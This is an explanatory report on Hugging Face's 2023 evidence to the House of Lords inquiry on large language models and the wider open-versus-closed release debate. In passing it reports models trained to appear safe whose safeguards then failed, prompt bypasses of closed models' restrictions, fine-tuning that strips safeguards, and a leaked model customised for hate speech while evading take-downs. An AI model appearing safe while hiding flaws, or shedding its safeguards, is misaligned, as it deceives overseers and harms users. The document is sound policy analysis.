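# Hugging Face's evidence to the House of Lords inquiry on large language models

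## The inquiry, the company and the meaning of "open"

On 1 September 2023, the AI company Hugging Face sent a few pages of written evidence to the Communications and Digital Committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the UK Parliament, for its inquiry into large language models. These models learn from huge collections of text to predict what comes next, and they power chatbots such as ChatGPT. Hugging Face runs the most widely used platform for sharing AI models, and part of its evidence concerned whether developers should let anyone download a model, known as open release, or keep the model and offer only access to it. Irene Solaiman, the company's head of global policy, answered the committee's questions in person on 8 November 2023. The committee published its report, *Large language models and generative AI*, on 2 February 2024.

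When developers release a model, they mainly release its weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. An open model has weights that anyone can download, with or without the code and the training data. The committee called such models "open access", though the common name is now "open-weight". The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, so outsiders can use the model only through the developer's own service, if at all.

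### The committee and its inquiry

A select committee is a group of members appointed by one of the Houses of Parliament to investigate a subject and report on it. Most House of Commons committees follow a single government department, while Lords committees take broader subjects because peers have more time than MPs and often have expertise of their own, according to UK Parliament's *Select Committees*. The Communications and Digital Committee covers the media, digital and creative industries. It had thirteen members during the inquiry, including its chair, the Conservative peer Baroness Stowell of Beeston.

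Such a committee gathers evidence and makes recommendations. It cannot make law or give orders to ministers or regulators. Under the House of Lords' *Companion to the Standing Orders*, committees may "send for persons, papers and records", but witnesses ordinarily attend voluntarily, and a formal summons is a last resort. A committee cannot compel people outside UK jurisdiction, so a US-based company like Hugging Face takes part largely by choice. The majority decides the report's final text. Members who disagree can propose amendments but cannot publish a minority report. The government has undertaken to reply in writing, within two months if possible, and the House may then debate the report, often on a motion that it "takes note", which commits nobody to any action.

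Written evidence is a document that a person or organisation sends to a committee, usually in answer to a list of questions the committee has published. Hugging Face's written evidence has the reference LLM0019. Oral evidence is given at a public hearing, where members question the witnesses they have invited. The difference affects how much weight a statement deserves, because an organisation writing to a committee can choose which questions to answer and how fully, while a witness at a hearing may have to respond to follow-up questions. Neither kind of evidence is usually given under oath, and a committee cannot test a claim as a court would.

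The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee opened this inquiry on 7 July 2023, accepted written submissions until 5 September and began hearings on 12 September. UK Parliament's inquiry page, *Large language models*, lists Solaiman in a November session with York software engineering professor John McDermid, Adriano Koshiyama of Holistic AI and Moez Draief of Mozilla.ai. Meta and Microsoft followed a week later, then several regulators and Google DeepMind, and finally the minister for AI, Viscount Camrose, on 28 November. The committee heard 41 witnesses and read over 900 pages of written evidence, of which Hugging Face's contribution was a small part. Peers debated the report on 21 November 2024, more than nine months after its publication and under a new government, on a "take note" motion recorded in Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI* (2024).

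The policy the committee set out to examine was the AI White Paper of March 2023, the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023). A white paper is a statement of what ministers plan to do, often ahead of legislation. In this one they proposed no new law for the time being and no new regulator. Existing regulators would apply five principles, each in its own field:

- AI systems should be safe, secure and robust
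- their workings should be open and explainable to a suitable degree
- they should treat people fairly
- someone should oversee them and answer for what they do
- people should be able to challenge a harmful decision and get a remedy

The principles had no statutory force, though ministers expected eventually to place a legal duty on regulators to have regard to them.

Large language models fitted this scheme awkwardly. The same model can end up inside a search engine, a medical device and a bank's software, and ministers accepted that no single regulator was likely to cover it. They nevertheless called specific action on such models "premature". The White Paper gave open models only a few sentences. Ministers thought that these models could widen access to the technology but could also do harm without adequate guardrails, and that they might make it harder to settle who is responsible for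 the result when one organisation trains a model and others build on it. The White Paper also suggested that the government might track powerful models by monitoring the computing power used to train them, perhaps with compulsory reports above a certain size. Ministers conceded, however, that this figure would be a poorer guide to who has a powerful model if development became increasingly open. A regulator can count the few organisations able to train a very large model much more easily than the people who have downloaded one.

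The committee took up the point in its call for evidence. SCL's *Communications and Digital Committee launches inquiry into large language models* (2023) lists the question "What are the implications of open-source models proliferating?" directly beneath one about whether the White Paper dealt adequately with language models. The word "proliferating" recalls arms control, but the question allowed witnesses to describe benefits as well as dangers. Hugging Face answered it under that heading.

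While the evidence was coming in, the government turned its attention to AI safety. The White Paper had mentioned existential risk, a threat to humanity as a whole, only as one of several unlikely but grave risks for a central team to monitor. By the summer, ministers had set up a Frontier AI Taskforce with £100 million to spend, led by the technology investor Ian Hogarth. Computer Weekly's *Lords begin inquiry into large language models* reports that Hogarth told the first hearing that eleven weeks of recruiting had brought ten specialists into government. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, was "a little nervous" that so much attention was going to so small a sum, when the national research funder spends around £7 billion a year. The government then held an international AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023, and the Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute.

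Solaiman appeared six days after the summit ended. The timing matters for open models in particular. Outside access to a model looks like part of the remedy if the chief worry is bias in a hiring tool, but it looks like the problem if the chief worry is misuse of a dangerous capability, since nobody can recall weights that people have already copied. In early 2024 the committee found that the government had "pivoted too far" towards a narrow idea of safety, but witnesses the previous autumn spoke while that shift was still under way.

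### Hugging Face and its interest in open release

Three French entrepreneurs founded Hugging Face in New York in 2016, according to the German broadcaster DW, and named it after an emoji. In its *Written evidence (LLM0019)*, the company called itself "community-oriented" and described an "open-source and open-science platform" that hosts models and datasets, does its own research and offers free teaching material. Developers upload models to the platform for other people to download, and some of those people upload altered versions.

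That description is fair, but it leaves out how the company makes money. Most of its users pay nothing. Sacra's *Hugging Face bet on workflow control*, by a firm that researches private companies, attributes most of the revenue to large customers who buy managed services: private storage, audit logs, and controls over which employees can use which model. Hugging Face also has partnerships with companies that provide computing power. Amazon built Hugging Face's models into its machine-learning service, and Microsoft lets customers run them from an Azure account and pay Azure for the computing. In August 2023, the month before the submission, Hugging Face and Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, announced a service that would let businesses choose an open model and reserve a cluster of Nvidia's processors to train it. According to Sacra's *Hugging Face monetizes distribution over infrastructure*,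 the cloud companies benefit because the models attract developers who take up capacity on their processors.

Hugging Face's business depends on a supply of models that people can download, because the platform cannot host closed ones. Each open model adds to the stock that attracts developers, some of whom work for organisations that will pay. A rule that made developers reluctant to publish weights, or that made a host answerable for what others upload, would therefore directly harm the business. The company was an interested party, but so were the sources of most of the evidence the committee received, and the committee observed that its witnesses' arguments were "shaped in part by stakeholders' particular interests". Hugging Face's interest is a reason to check its claims against other evidence, but not to assume that they are false. Its interests also only partly conflicted with those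 of the large technology firms. Microsoft was backing OpenAI and Amazon had a stake in Anthropic, two of the leading closed developers, but both firms were also selling computing power to people who used Hugging Face's open models.

Hugging Face was well funded in 2023 but had fairly little revenue. It raised $235 million that year at a valuation of $4.5 billion, in a round that included Nvidia. Sacra's *Hugging Face* estimates the company's annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current subscriptions and contracts, at about $30 million in August 2023. The year-end figure is uncertain because Sacra gives $35 million in one place and $70 million in another.

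By September 2026 revenue was running at about $150 million a year. The platform held three million models and half a million datasets, and served 18 million users and 200,000 companies, according to *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 3 September Nvidia agreed to buy the company for roughly 86 times its revenue. That price makes sense only if Nvidia values the platform's position more than its present income. According to *It's official* (Nusca, 2026), Nvidia wanted the company because big customers such as OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft are designing their own chips, and open models could provide a different source of demand. Hugging Face had reportedly turned down $500 million from Nvidia a year earlier because its founders wanted to stay independent.

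Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has promised that the platform will stay open and that developers will be free to use other makers' hardware. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) says the thing to watch is whether Nvidia will still nudge them towards its own products. *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the US Justice Department is examining whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI. The sale had not closed by 4 December 2026, when EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported a target of the first half of 2027.

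Hugging Face, which argued for openness before the Lords, now faces a question about market concentration, the control of a market by a few firms. It would be a mistake to interpret its 2023 evidence in this light, because Nvidia was then a minor shareholder and a business partner. Hugging Face's policy position has stayed much the same. Fortune (2026) reports that its chief executive, Clément Delangue, signed a letter in 2026 with Nvidia's Jensen Huang and more than twenty other companies, urging the US government to support open models rather than restrict them.

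### What a downloaded model allows, and why "open source" is in dispute

BLOOM is an open model released in 2022 by BigScience, an international research project that Hugging Face coordinated. It is at the fully open end of the release gradient, Solaiman's scale of ways to publish a model. Its 176 billion weights take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, which is too much for a home computer but manageable for a university or a medium-sized firm with the right hardware.

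Suppose an archive wants short summaries of a collection of private letters in Portuguese, one of the languages BLOOM was trained on. Its staff can download the weights and run the model on the archive's own machines, so no letter leaves the building. If the summaries are poor, they can fine-tune the model by training it further on, say, a few thousand letters paired with good summaries, which adjusts the weights for the task. They can look inside the model while it runs and test it for bias as often as they like. They can also publish their altered version for other archives, and their own copy will keep working if BigScience removes the original.

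With a closed model, the archive would have hosted access, sending each letter to the developer's computers and getting a summary back. This is much less trouble, and in 2023 the summaries would probably have been better, since the most capable models were closed. But the developer sees the traffic, sets the price, and can change or withdraw the model. Some developers sell fine-tuning as a service, but the customer never receives the resulting weights. The developer's control also lets it block a customer who is producing fraudulent emails, or repair a fault for every user at once. BigScience can do neither with copies of BLOOM that other people hold, and someone with the skill to fine-tune a model for summaries can also fine-tune one to drop its safeguards.

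A hosted model can be open or closed, since anyone with a server can host an open model for others, a service Hugging Face sells. Developers of either kind can also publish a model card, a short document in which they describe how they made and tested the model and what it is for. The archive's staff can check BLOOM's card against the model itself, whereas the customer of a closed service can test the model only through the access the service provides.

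Whether BLOOM is "open source" depends on how the term is applied to language models. In software, it is generally understood to mean that anyone may read, change and share the source code and use the program for any purpose. Programmers also need the source code to rebuild the program. A language model has no single equivalent. The training code is only a small part of it, and the weights that training produces cannot be read like code. Rebuilding the model also requires the training data and a great deal of computing power. Some people therefore call any model with downloadable weights open source, while others insist on the code and the data. People also disagree about licences. BigScience lets anyone use and modify BLOOM but forbids a list of harmful uses, and the traditional definition of open source does not allow restrictions on use.

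The argument over what counts as "open" is partly about credit, because the term has a good reputation in software. It could also have legal consequences. Hugging Face suggested in its evidence that UK regulators consult academics and open-source developers "when designing exemption regimes", and if a rule exempts open-source models from some duty, someone has to decide which models qualify.

Official documents in 2023 used inconsistent terms for open models. The government's White Paper used "open-source" without defining it. The Competition and Markets Authority, the UK's competition regulator, applied the term to models "released as trained weights" in a diagram that the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee reprinted. The committee considered "open-source" too contested and instead used "open access", a term from the Oxford Internet Institute's evidence, for models whose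 developers tend to share more of the code, design and training data and may also publish the weights. Hugging Face preferred to drop the word "source" and talk about open models more broadly.

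## What Hugging Face argued, in writing and in person

Hugging Face's written evidence is roughly 1,400 words long, and only two paragraphs deal directly with open models. The rest covers social harms, the poor state of testing and what regulators might do. The company took the committee's questions in order and skipped any on which it had no "specific, actionable feedback". It answered questions 2 to 5 but not question 1, which Holistic AI summarised as how language models will develop over the next three years, and it gave the committee no forecast. This is a gap because the danger of publishing a model's weights depends a good deal on what future models can do.

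### Harms, tests and requests to regulators

When asked about the greatest opportunities, Hugging Face chose modest ones that it thought other companies neglected. People who do not speak could help design a model that offers them a choice of things to say. Children learning English could write stories with a model's help. Developers could seek consent from the people whose work goes into training data, or pay them. The company also suggested a single-player version of the parlour game Balderdash.

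The risks Hugging Face described were mostly social, and it singled out harm to marginalised communities. It considered some of them measurable, including stereotyping, uneven performance for different groups, loss of privacy, environmental costs and the burden on workers who label data and moderate content. A second list, of risks to society as a whole, included "concentration of authority" between "inequality, marginalization, and violence" and "labor and creativity". The company did not explain the phrase or return to it. Neither list included weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control, which dominated that autumn's AI Safety Summit.

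Hugging Face was more specific about testing. It wrote that developers had no standard way to evaluate a language model for complex social effects, and that existing tests left large gaps. Bias tests tended to measure whatever was easy to count, and researchers had written more of them for gender than for age, religion or disability. The company wanted more money for this work, shared places to do it, and more information about where companies were using their models, since a risk is easiest to judge in context. This matters for regulation because a law requiring a model to pass a safety test is of little use until people agree on the test.

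Hugging Face supported the transparency measures and feedback mechanisms in the government's White Paper but did not say whether language models needed a tailored regime. It also did not answer the committee's question about whether UK regulators had enough expertise. It recommended that developers document their models, for instance with model cards, and that researchers have access to models and legal protection when they study them. It also wanted the government to provide public computing power, following the US National AI Research Resource, a programme that gives researchers computing and data. It said any binding requirements should be proportionate to how people use a system, taking into account its sector, risk and popularity.

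The popularity criterion could disadvantage open developers. A widely downloaded model would be subject to heavier duties, even though its developer might know very little about how people were using it. Hugging Face did not discuss who would have to comply in that case.

Hugging Face wanted regulators to protect open development where this fitted "the requirements of more accountable and democratic technology". The company did not ask for a blanket exemption from regulation, though by requesting consultation on exemptions it assumed that there would be some. The European Union was then negotiating its AI Act, and Hugging Face had sent comments on the proposal in July 2023. In *AI Policy @🤗: Open ML Considerations in the EU AI Act*, the company asked for rules that took better account of "open, modular, and collaborative" development.

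### The argument about open models

The committee had asked what would follow if open-source models proliferated. Hugging Face replied that a language model has many components, and that a developer has to consider all of them when releasing it. Release is therefore a spectrum from fully closed to fully open, and every position on it has drawbacks. The company also argued that a model can cause harm at any level of access.

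Hugging Face then compared three points on the spectrum from closed to open release. The developer of a fully closed model may lack outside experts to help it find and reduce risks. People can use a hosted model to produce disinformation, but the developer can learn from users' feedback. A fully open model helps more people do research but "risks misuse". Because each method of release leaves some risk, the company concluded that researchers must develop safeguards alongside the models.

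Hugging Face's defence of openness was qualified. The company thought that wider access would help outsiders audit models, reduce their risks and find valuable uses, but it conceded the main objection in the same answer. Its conclusion was about safeguards, and a closed model's developer could accept it without publishing anything. Hugging Face was right that all models carry risk, but this does not show that the risks are similar in size, and the company did not compare them. It also did not mention how hard it is to withdraw weights after publication, which members later raised with Solaiman.

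The written evidence contains no worked example of openness improving safety, although the company had one available. Delangue (2023), in *Written Testimony of Clement Delangue*, had made much the same argument to a committee of the US House of Representatives ten weeks earlier. He cited research on watermarking, which hides a signal in AI-generated text so that software can detect it. Researchers at the University of Maryland had tested their method on OPT, an open model from Meta. Delangue also cited a Stanford study of how well developers complied with the draft EU AI Act, in which BigScience was the only one to score above 75%, while several developers, including Anthropic, scored below 25%. The watermarking research is better evidence for the Lords' question because it shows outsiders building a safeguard with an open model, while the Stanford study doesn't measure how often people misuse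 a model.

### The release gradient

Solaiman had set out the spectrum in detail in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (February 2023). The paper covers generative models that developers announced between 2018 and 2022 and describes six levels of release. One level is access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the developer's software.

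| Level | What outsiders can do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | See only what the developer chooses to show | Google's Imagen, DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | Use more of the system as the developer releases it in steps | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Enter a request and receive an output | Midjourney |
| Cloud-based or API | Query the model from their own software, and sometimes fine-tune it | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
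| Downloadable | Run and alter the weights, but without some other components, such as the training data | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Examine and reuse every component | EleutherAI's GPT-J, BigScience's BLOOM |

Systems towards the bottom of the table are easier for outsiders to audit and study but harder for the developer to control. A developer that serves a model through an API can limit how much each customer generates, but it cannot do this for a downloaded copy. A licence that forbids harmful uses is a weak substitute because the developer cannot see most of what people do with their copies.

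The developer can also vet applicants for access, a practice called gating, at the hosted, API and downloadable levels. Gating works best when the developer keeps the model on its own servers, since an approved researcher can send a downloaded file to someone else. Staged release can also fail. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after twelve days.

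Staged release fits awkwardly among the six levels because it describes a timetable more than an amount of access. OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019, and the model could now count as downloadable. Solaiman therefore placed each system according to its original release. On that basis, developers became more restrictive after GPT-2. Language models with fewer than six billion weights tended to be fairly open, while more powerful ones, especially from large companies, tended to be closed.

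The gradient lets a regulator write rules for a particular kind of access instead of relying on the disputed term "open source". It does not establish which level is safe enough, and Solaiman acknowledged that nobody had a clear standard for when a system was safe to release widely. She called for documentation, outside expertise and public investment at every level.

### Solaiman's answers at the hearing

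Solaiman had little time to present any of this. According to the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), she told members she had "so much to add" to the first answer on open and closed models, and they asked her to be brief. The chair wanted to hear only new points or disagreements.

Solaiman agreed with Moez Draief of Mozilla.ai that regulators did not face a straight choice between open and closed, and she offered to send the committee her paper. She emphasised that "what is really important in openness is disclosure". Model cards and similar documents for datasets let researchers, customers and regulators see what a developer has released. Much less was known about how developers decided to release, because they rarely published their reasoning and had almost full control over the method. She cited BLOOM as a project that had documented everything, but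 said that developers had no set standard to follow.

Baroness Harding then asked, to be deliberately provocative, whether the arguments for both closed and open models were just commercial self-interest. Solaiman accepted that regulators should be somewhat sceptical of anyone from industry, including her. She said many researchers she met at conferences were afraid they would not be able to do their work, particularly on social questions.

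Her explanation distinguished openness from access. Publishing a large model's weights doesn't help a researcher who has no computer capable of running it. An API that returns answers to questions isn't enough for a researcher who needs to look further into the model to reduce its bias. Hugging Face had therefore asked for public computing as well as openness.

Lord Hall asked whether models that met certain criteria should have to pass safety tests before release, and whether this might harm open models. Solaiman said risk assessments before release were "necessary" but could not find everything. Economists could not measure a model's full effect on jobs, for example, until employers had been using it for some time. Developers therefore had to keep assessing models after release.

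She also doubted how much a test score could show. One popular test of gender bias treats gender as binary. It provides some information but cannot predict how a model will behave in a particular workplace or service. She wanted outsiders with varied backgrounds to take part, as community college students had done that August at Defcon, a hacking conference, where they learned to probe models for faults. She said government should build its own expertise in each area of risk and use independent auditors. She did not answer Lord Hall's question about harm to open models, but Draief did.

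The chair pressed further on testing, asking how anyone could test an open model before deployment if private companies were going to fine-tune it afterwards. Solaiman replied that developers had adopted a strong norm of publishing model cards, which generally included the results of early evaluations. She said that almost all popular models had one, as did every model on Hugging Face's platform, and that researchers could then examine the model further.

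This was only a partial answer, because a card written at release describes the original model, and someone who fine-tunes it can change the behaviour that the developer tested. Solaiman also acknowledged that cards had no required contents. Five months earlier, in comments to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, Hugging Face had itself written that documentation was insufficient because a small, mostly technical team can find only so many of its own system's biases, especially when its main concern is performance. It credited outside researchers with exposing bias in commercial face recognition, image generators and chatbots.

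### Whether the company warned of market concentration

Neither the written evidence nor Solaiman's testimony warns that a few companies might control the market for language models. The phrase "concentration of authority" is too vague to count as such a warning, because authority can belong to a government or an army as easily as to a company, and the words around it in the list are about inequality, violence and work. At the hearing, the chair began by saying that she hoped to explore whether safety requirements might "entrench big tech", which gave Solaiman a chance to raise the issue. Solaiman spoke instead about disclosure, research and testing, while Draief raised competition.

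The company did hold this view. In her February paper, Solaiman called the danger of concentrated power one of the most prominent arguments for giving people access to AI systems. Large technology companies had the data, the computing power and the means to sell a product, a position she described as "monopolization". They could also influence the direction of research and impose the values of the mainly Western places where they were based. Her whole gradient is based on a tension between concentrating power and controlling risk, but the summary Hugging Face gave the Lords included the risks and omitted the concentration of power.

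Two other statements from June 2023 come close to the argument that people remember. Delangue told Congress that the field was "dominated by a few high-resource organizations" and that wider access would encourage competition. In its comments to the NTIA, Hugging Face warned against accountability rules that would "enshrine the role of a few companies" in shaping AI. This warning is about regulatory capture as much as markets, because rules can strengthen the firms best able to comply with them. The company asked the US government to make compliance easier for non-profits, academics and smaller businesses.

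According to its own list of policy submissions, Hugging Face also responded to the UK's White Paper in June 2023. It mentions that response in its evidence to the Lords but does not repeat any of the arguments. The response went to the government, so any warning about competition in it would not be part of the Lords evidence.

Hugging Face made the fullest version of this argument in March 2024, a month after the committee had reported, when an NTIA consultation asked what models with widely available weights offered for competition. Hugging Face (2024) replied that open weights were "particularly relevant to mitigating market concentration at the data level". The company argued that training was becoming cheaper, so control of good data was the next likely source of monopoly. The provider of a closed service may gain from the data that businesses pass through it, while a business that runs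 an open model on its own machines can keep that data and its value. Developers had also adapted open models to run on a single graphics processor, or even an ordinary processor, which made customers less dependent on the large cloud companies.

This mechanism is plausible, but the company supported it with an estimate of the value of software that businesses already depend on. The estimate was that open-source software was worth $8.8 trillion to its users and cost a little over $4 billion to produce, and the company described investment in open technology as paying off more than a thousandfold. Hugging Face (2025) went further in a submission to the White House, suggesting that $4 billion invested in open systems could generate $8 trillion. The estimate does not show what another $4 billion would produce, especially if a government spent it on models.

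In the 2025 submission, however, Hugging Face made the competition case more openly than in anything it sent to the Lords. It argued that open models would free customers from dependence on a single supplier, and that publishers' data deals with closed developers, worth hundreds of millions of dollars, threatened to shut out small open developers. It wanted the US government to reserve part of its publicly funded computing for open-source projects. Solaiman was one of the submission's three signatories. The 2026 submissions on the company's list, all to US agencies, cover the security of AI agents, the AI workforce and scientific research.

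The questions account for some of this difference. The NTIA asked explicitly about competition, while the Lords asked only a general question about open models. But Delangue had raised competition in Congress without being asked, so the company could have done the same in its evidence to the Lords.

### How its view of openness developed

*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) expands on Solaiman's distinction between openness and access. It argues that debate had focused too much on which components a developer publishes and too little on who can use them. It divides access into resourcing, meaning the hardware and money needed; technical usability, such as whether there is a simple interface; and utility, which includes the languages a model handles and the quality of its documentation.

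By their figures, Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, needs at least eight of Nvidia's H100 processors when its weights are stored in a compressed form. At about $25,000 each, the processors would cost $200,000, not including servers. At its original precision, and with enough memory for its longest inputs, the model needs twelve processors, or about $300,000. DeepSeek v3, an open Chinese model, needs around $256,000 of hardware. But a customer could use the closed GPT-4 through an API for $10 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input. A researcher with a small budget could therefore have better practical access to GPT-4, though without seeing its weights. People can also rent processors or pay someone else to host an open model, and smaller versions of DeepSeek's reasoning model run on a single processor. The barrier is therefore highest for those who want to run the largest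 models themselves.

The same reasoning applies to misuse. A simple interface helps both doctors and fraudsters who have no technical training, whether the model behind it is open or closed. But Solaiman and colleagues accepted that it may be impossible to monitor someone running a model on their own hardware.

None of this reversed Solaiman's earlier position, since she had already pointed out in the February 2023 paper that many people lack the hardware to run a model they are free to download. Hugging Face's account of risk changed more. In 2023 it told the Lords that a fully open model "risks misuse", but in March 2024 it told the NTIA that the risks of open-weight models were in most cases "broadly similar to any other part of a software system". It made exceptions, and called non-consensual intimate images the most serious and pressing risk.

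It also gave the NTIA something the Lords had not received, a test for when open weights are more dangerous than an API. First, the model must increase risk at all, by making a new kind of attack possible or an existing one cheaper for people who could not build a suitable model themselves. Then three further conditions must hold:

- the attacker needs to fine-tune the model in a way that the API does not allow
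- software can easily recognise the harmful output, so the API's owner could block it
- the API's safeguards withstand basic attempts to get round them

In 2024 the third condition often failed, because users could bypass closed models' restrictions fairly easily with prompts. That helped the case for open models. But if closed developers improve their safeguards, open weights will be relatively more dangerous by Hugging Face's own test, even if the open models have not changed.

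The White House submission of March 2025 contains no such test and does not repeat the company's admission to the Lords about misuse. It presents open models as a source of security, since an organisation can inspect them and run them on computers with no internet connection. Solaiman signed the submission a month after *Beyond Release*, which she co-wrote, warned that malicious users could run and adapt models unmonitored. The White House had asked for ideas to strengthen American AI, and the company presented the part of its view that suited that request.

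## Where witnesses disagreed about open release

Baroness Harding asked only one panel about self-interest, but her question applies to every company that gave evidence. Stability AI published open models, and its head of public policy, Ben Brooks, asked ministers to support them. Meta also published open models, and it opposed a licensing system that might have made publishing them harder. Microsoft, which was backing OpenAI, a developer of closed models, proposed that system. Google DeepMind, which kept its most advanced models closed, advised caution about which models to release openly. Adriano Koshiyama, whose company Holistic AI audits AI systems, told the Communications and Digital Committee that he was "a big believer in auditing".

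Witnesses with nothing to sell also had ties to interested organisations. Neil Lawrence holds a chair at Cambridge named after DeepMind, though he spoke for himself and criticised the large technology companies. Bean, Kirk and colleagues from the Oxford Internet Institute disclosed in *written evidence (LLM0074)* that one of their group of six also worked for the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Several witnesses made concessions against their own side, and these deserve more weight than claims in its favour.

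### Whether outside scrutiny makes open models safer

Moez Draief of Mozilla.ai, a sister company to the maker of the Firefox browser, argued for open release by pointing to the history of software. Most web browsers and much of cloud computing now run on open-source code. He told the committee that when many people can examine a model, they test it in different settings and offer fixes, whereas a few engineers in one part of the world would miss problems. He also said that some companies trained models to appear safe, but the safeguards failed soon after deployment and no one knew why. People with closer access to the model, he argued, would find the cause more easily.

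OpenUK's *written evidence (LLM0115)* makes the same case with a programmers' saying, "many eyes make bugs shallow". OpenUK, which represents British open-source businesses, cited a 2021 security flaw to warn about proprietary products containing undisclosed open-source code that is then left unrepaired. However, the flaw originated in open code, so openness had not prevented it.

These examples are all software, which a programmer can repair by changing the faulty lines and issuing an update. A language model has no faulty lines to change, so somebody has to train it further, check that the training hasn't introduced other faults, publish the new version, and persuade everyone running the old one to switch.

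Koshiyama said academics had shown many times that facial-recognition models on GitHub, a site for sharing code, were biased by race, gender and age. No one had produced a repaired open version, and people were still using the originals in working products. A company selling a closed alternative could pay an outside organisation to test it, and could accept liability if the product went wrong.

Koshiyama was relaying an argument for closed systems from a client, a large IT corporation. He described what such a supplier could do but did not say that any had done it. Outside researchers had also found bias in commercial face recognition, as Hugging Face had told US officials. When Koshiyama himself audited AI systems for a UK government body in 2019 and 2020, he found open models "much easier" because he had everything he needed to test them. With closed models, he had to deal with the company's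 IT staff and developers. His evidence as a whole suggests that openness helps people find faults but does not make anyone responsible for fixing them.

John McDermid, the York professor of software engineering, doubted that openness helped much with finding a model's flaws. He wanted to know whether the training data resembled the people the system would be used on, and he would learn nothing from looking at "2 million or 2 billion neuron weightings". A model that recommends treatment for adults with sepsis may give bad advice on a children's ward, and nobody could discover this by reading its weights. Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind, told the committee two weeks later that even someone who knew all of a model's hundreds of billions of weights would not know its effect on users, because developers build models into larger systems with their own safeguards.

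Jonas Andrulis, the founder of the German AI company Aleph Alpha, thought that documenting training data made little difference. He was more worried about businesses relying on functions hidden behind a supplier's API, which they could not inspect or run on their own premises.

McDermid was right that nobody can read a model's weights as they would read a report, but auditors who have the weights can test the model as often as they like. His objection is therefore a much stronger argument against the claim that open weights make a model understandable than against the claim that they make it easier to test.

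The largest open models need expensive hardware, which also limits how many people can do this testing. The many examiners Draief described are therefore easiest to find for small models, which worry governments least. Bean and colleagues suggested that the government consider requiring documentation of open models and their datasets. This would provide some of the information McDermid wanted, but it would not establish who should repair a fault.

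### Whether anyone can recall a harmful open model

Ian Hogarth of the Frontier AI Taskforce warned the committee at its first hearing that open release could lead to "irreversible proliferation". He argued that a closed system gives a government something closer to an off switch, while open release makes it harder to introduce a technology cautiously and withdraw it if it proves dangerous. He gave the example of people fine-tuning open image generators to produce child sexual abuse material. He also pointed out that biologists do not share everything, and that they conduct experiments that make viruses more dangerous only in secure laboratories.

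Brooks accepted that a developer cannot take back a model after releasing it openly, even though Stability AI had published one of the best-known open image generators. "Once the genie is out of the bottle, it is out of the bottle," he said. Ghahramani, speaking about copyright, agreed that people can do whatever they want with a model once a developer releases it openly. He thought it would be harder to protect writers and artists if every model had open weights.

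The day before Solaiman gave evidence, a legal expert told the committee that nobody could correct false information in a model after its release. People had to wait for the next version, and the old one did not disappear, whereas a software update replaces the old version. When the chair raised this with Solaiman, she replied that changing the training data would probably be very expensive and take time. She added that Hugging Face could take some weights down from its platform, so "there is a level of availability that can change".

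Her answer was accurate but limited. Brooks had said that Stability AI's altered version of Meta's Llama 2 was downloaded about 300,000 times in a month. If Hugging Face removed such a model, nobody else could download it from that page, but copies already downloaded would still work. Anyone with a copy could upload it to another site, or fine-tune it and publish the result under a new name, and each host would have to find and remove these versions separately. A business that had built the model into a product might never learn of the removal.

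Removing a model still makes it harder to find, especially for people with little technical skill, and works best before many people have downloaded it. The host can have very little time to act. The committee's report gives the example of LLaMA, Meta's first large open model, which someone leaked on the online forum 4chan. Within two weeks users had reportedly customised it to produce hate speech, and they evaded take-down notices, which order a website to remove something it hosts.

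OpenUK, by contrast, concluded from the leak that malicious users generally get hold of new technology anyway, and that the risks of open models were largely the same as those of closed ones. The leak is good evidence against vetted downloads, because Meta had been giving LLaMA's weights to approved researchers and one leaked copy defeated that control. But a developer that offers only hosted access does not distribute the weights, so a thief would have to break into its systems to get them. The leak is therefore weak evidence against keeping a model closed.

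Six days after Solaiman's appearance, the chair asked Meta and Microsoft whether a company could recall an unsafe model like any other product. Rob Sherman, a vice-president at Meta, said it depended on the technology and how people were using it. He then spoke about checks before release, guidance for businesses and licence terms. Microsoft's Owen Larter agreed when the chair asked whether she could move on.

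If nobody can withdraw an open model after publication, its safety depends heavily on what the developer does beforehand. Larter wanted developers to think very carefully before opening the next generation of highly capable models, which people might use in cyberattacks or to make biological weapons. Sherman also accepted that developers should sometimes limit a model's release or not release it at all.

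Brooks thought several layers of protection could make misuse harder. A developer can train a model to avoid harmful behaviour, a chatbot's provider can filter requests and answers, and social media companies can detect harmful material before it spreads. Only the training is built into an open model's weights, so someone running a private copy can leave out the filters. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse material from the internet, found that offenders could use image software offline "with no opportunity for detection", according to the committee's report.

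Training is not a reliable protection either. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told the committee that developers were trying to make AI systems safe after building them, when they should have been designing safe systems from the start. One way to design a safer system is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that users can extract less of it.

In October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot released the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing cyberattack material from its training, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, and this reduction applies to every downloaded copy. But the previous model had scored only 33%, so the new one was still far better at hacking. Much of the skill probably comes from a general ability to write and understand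 software, which a developer could not remove without making the model less useful. Someone with suitable data and enough computing power could also try to train the missing knowledge back in.

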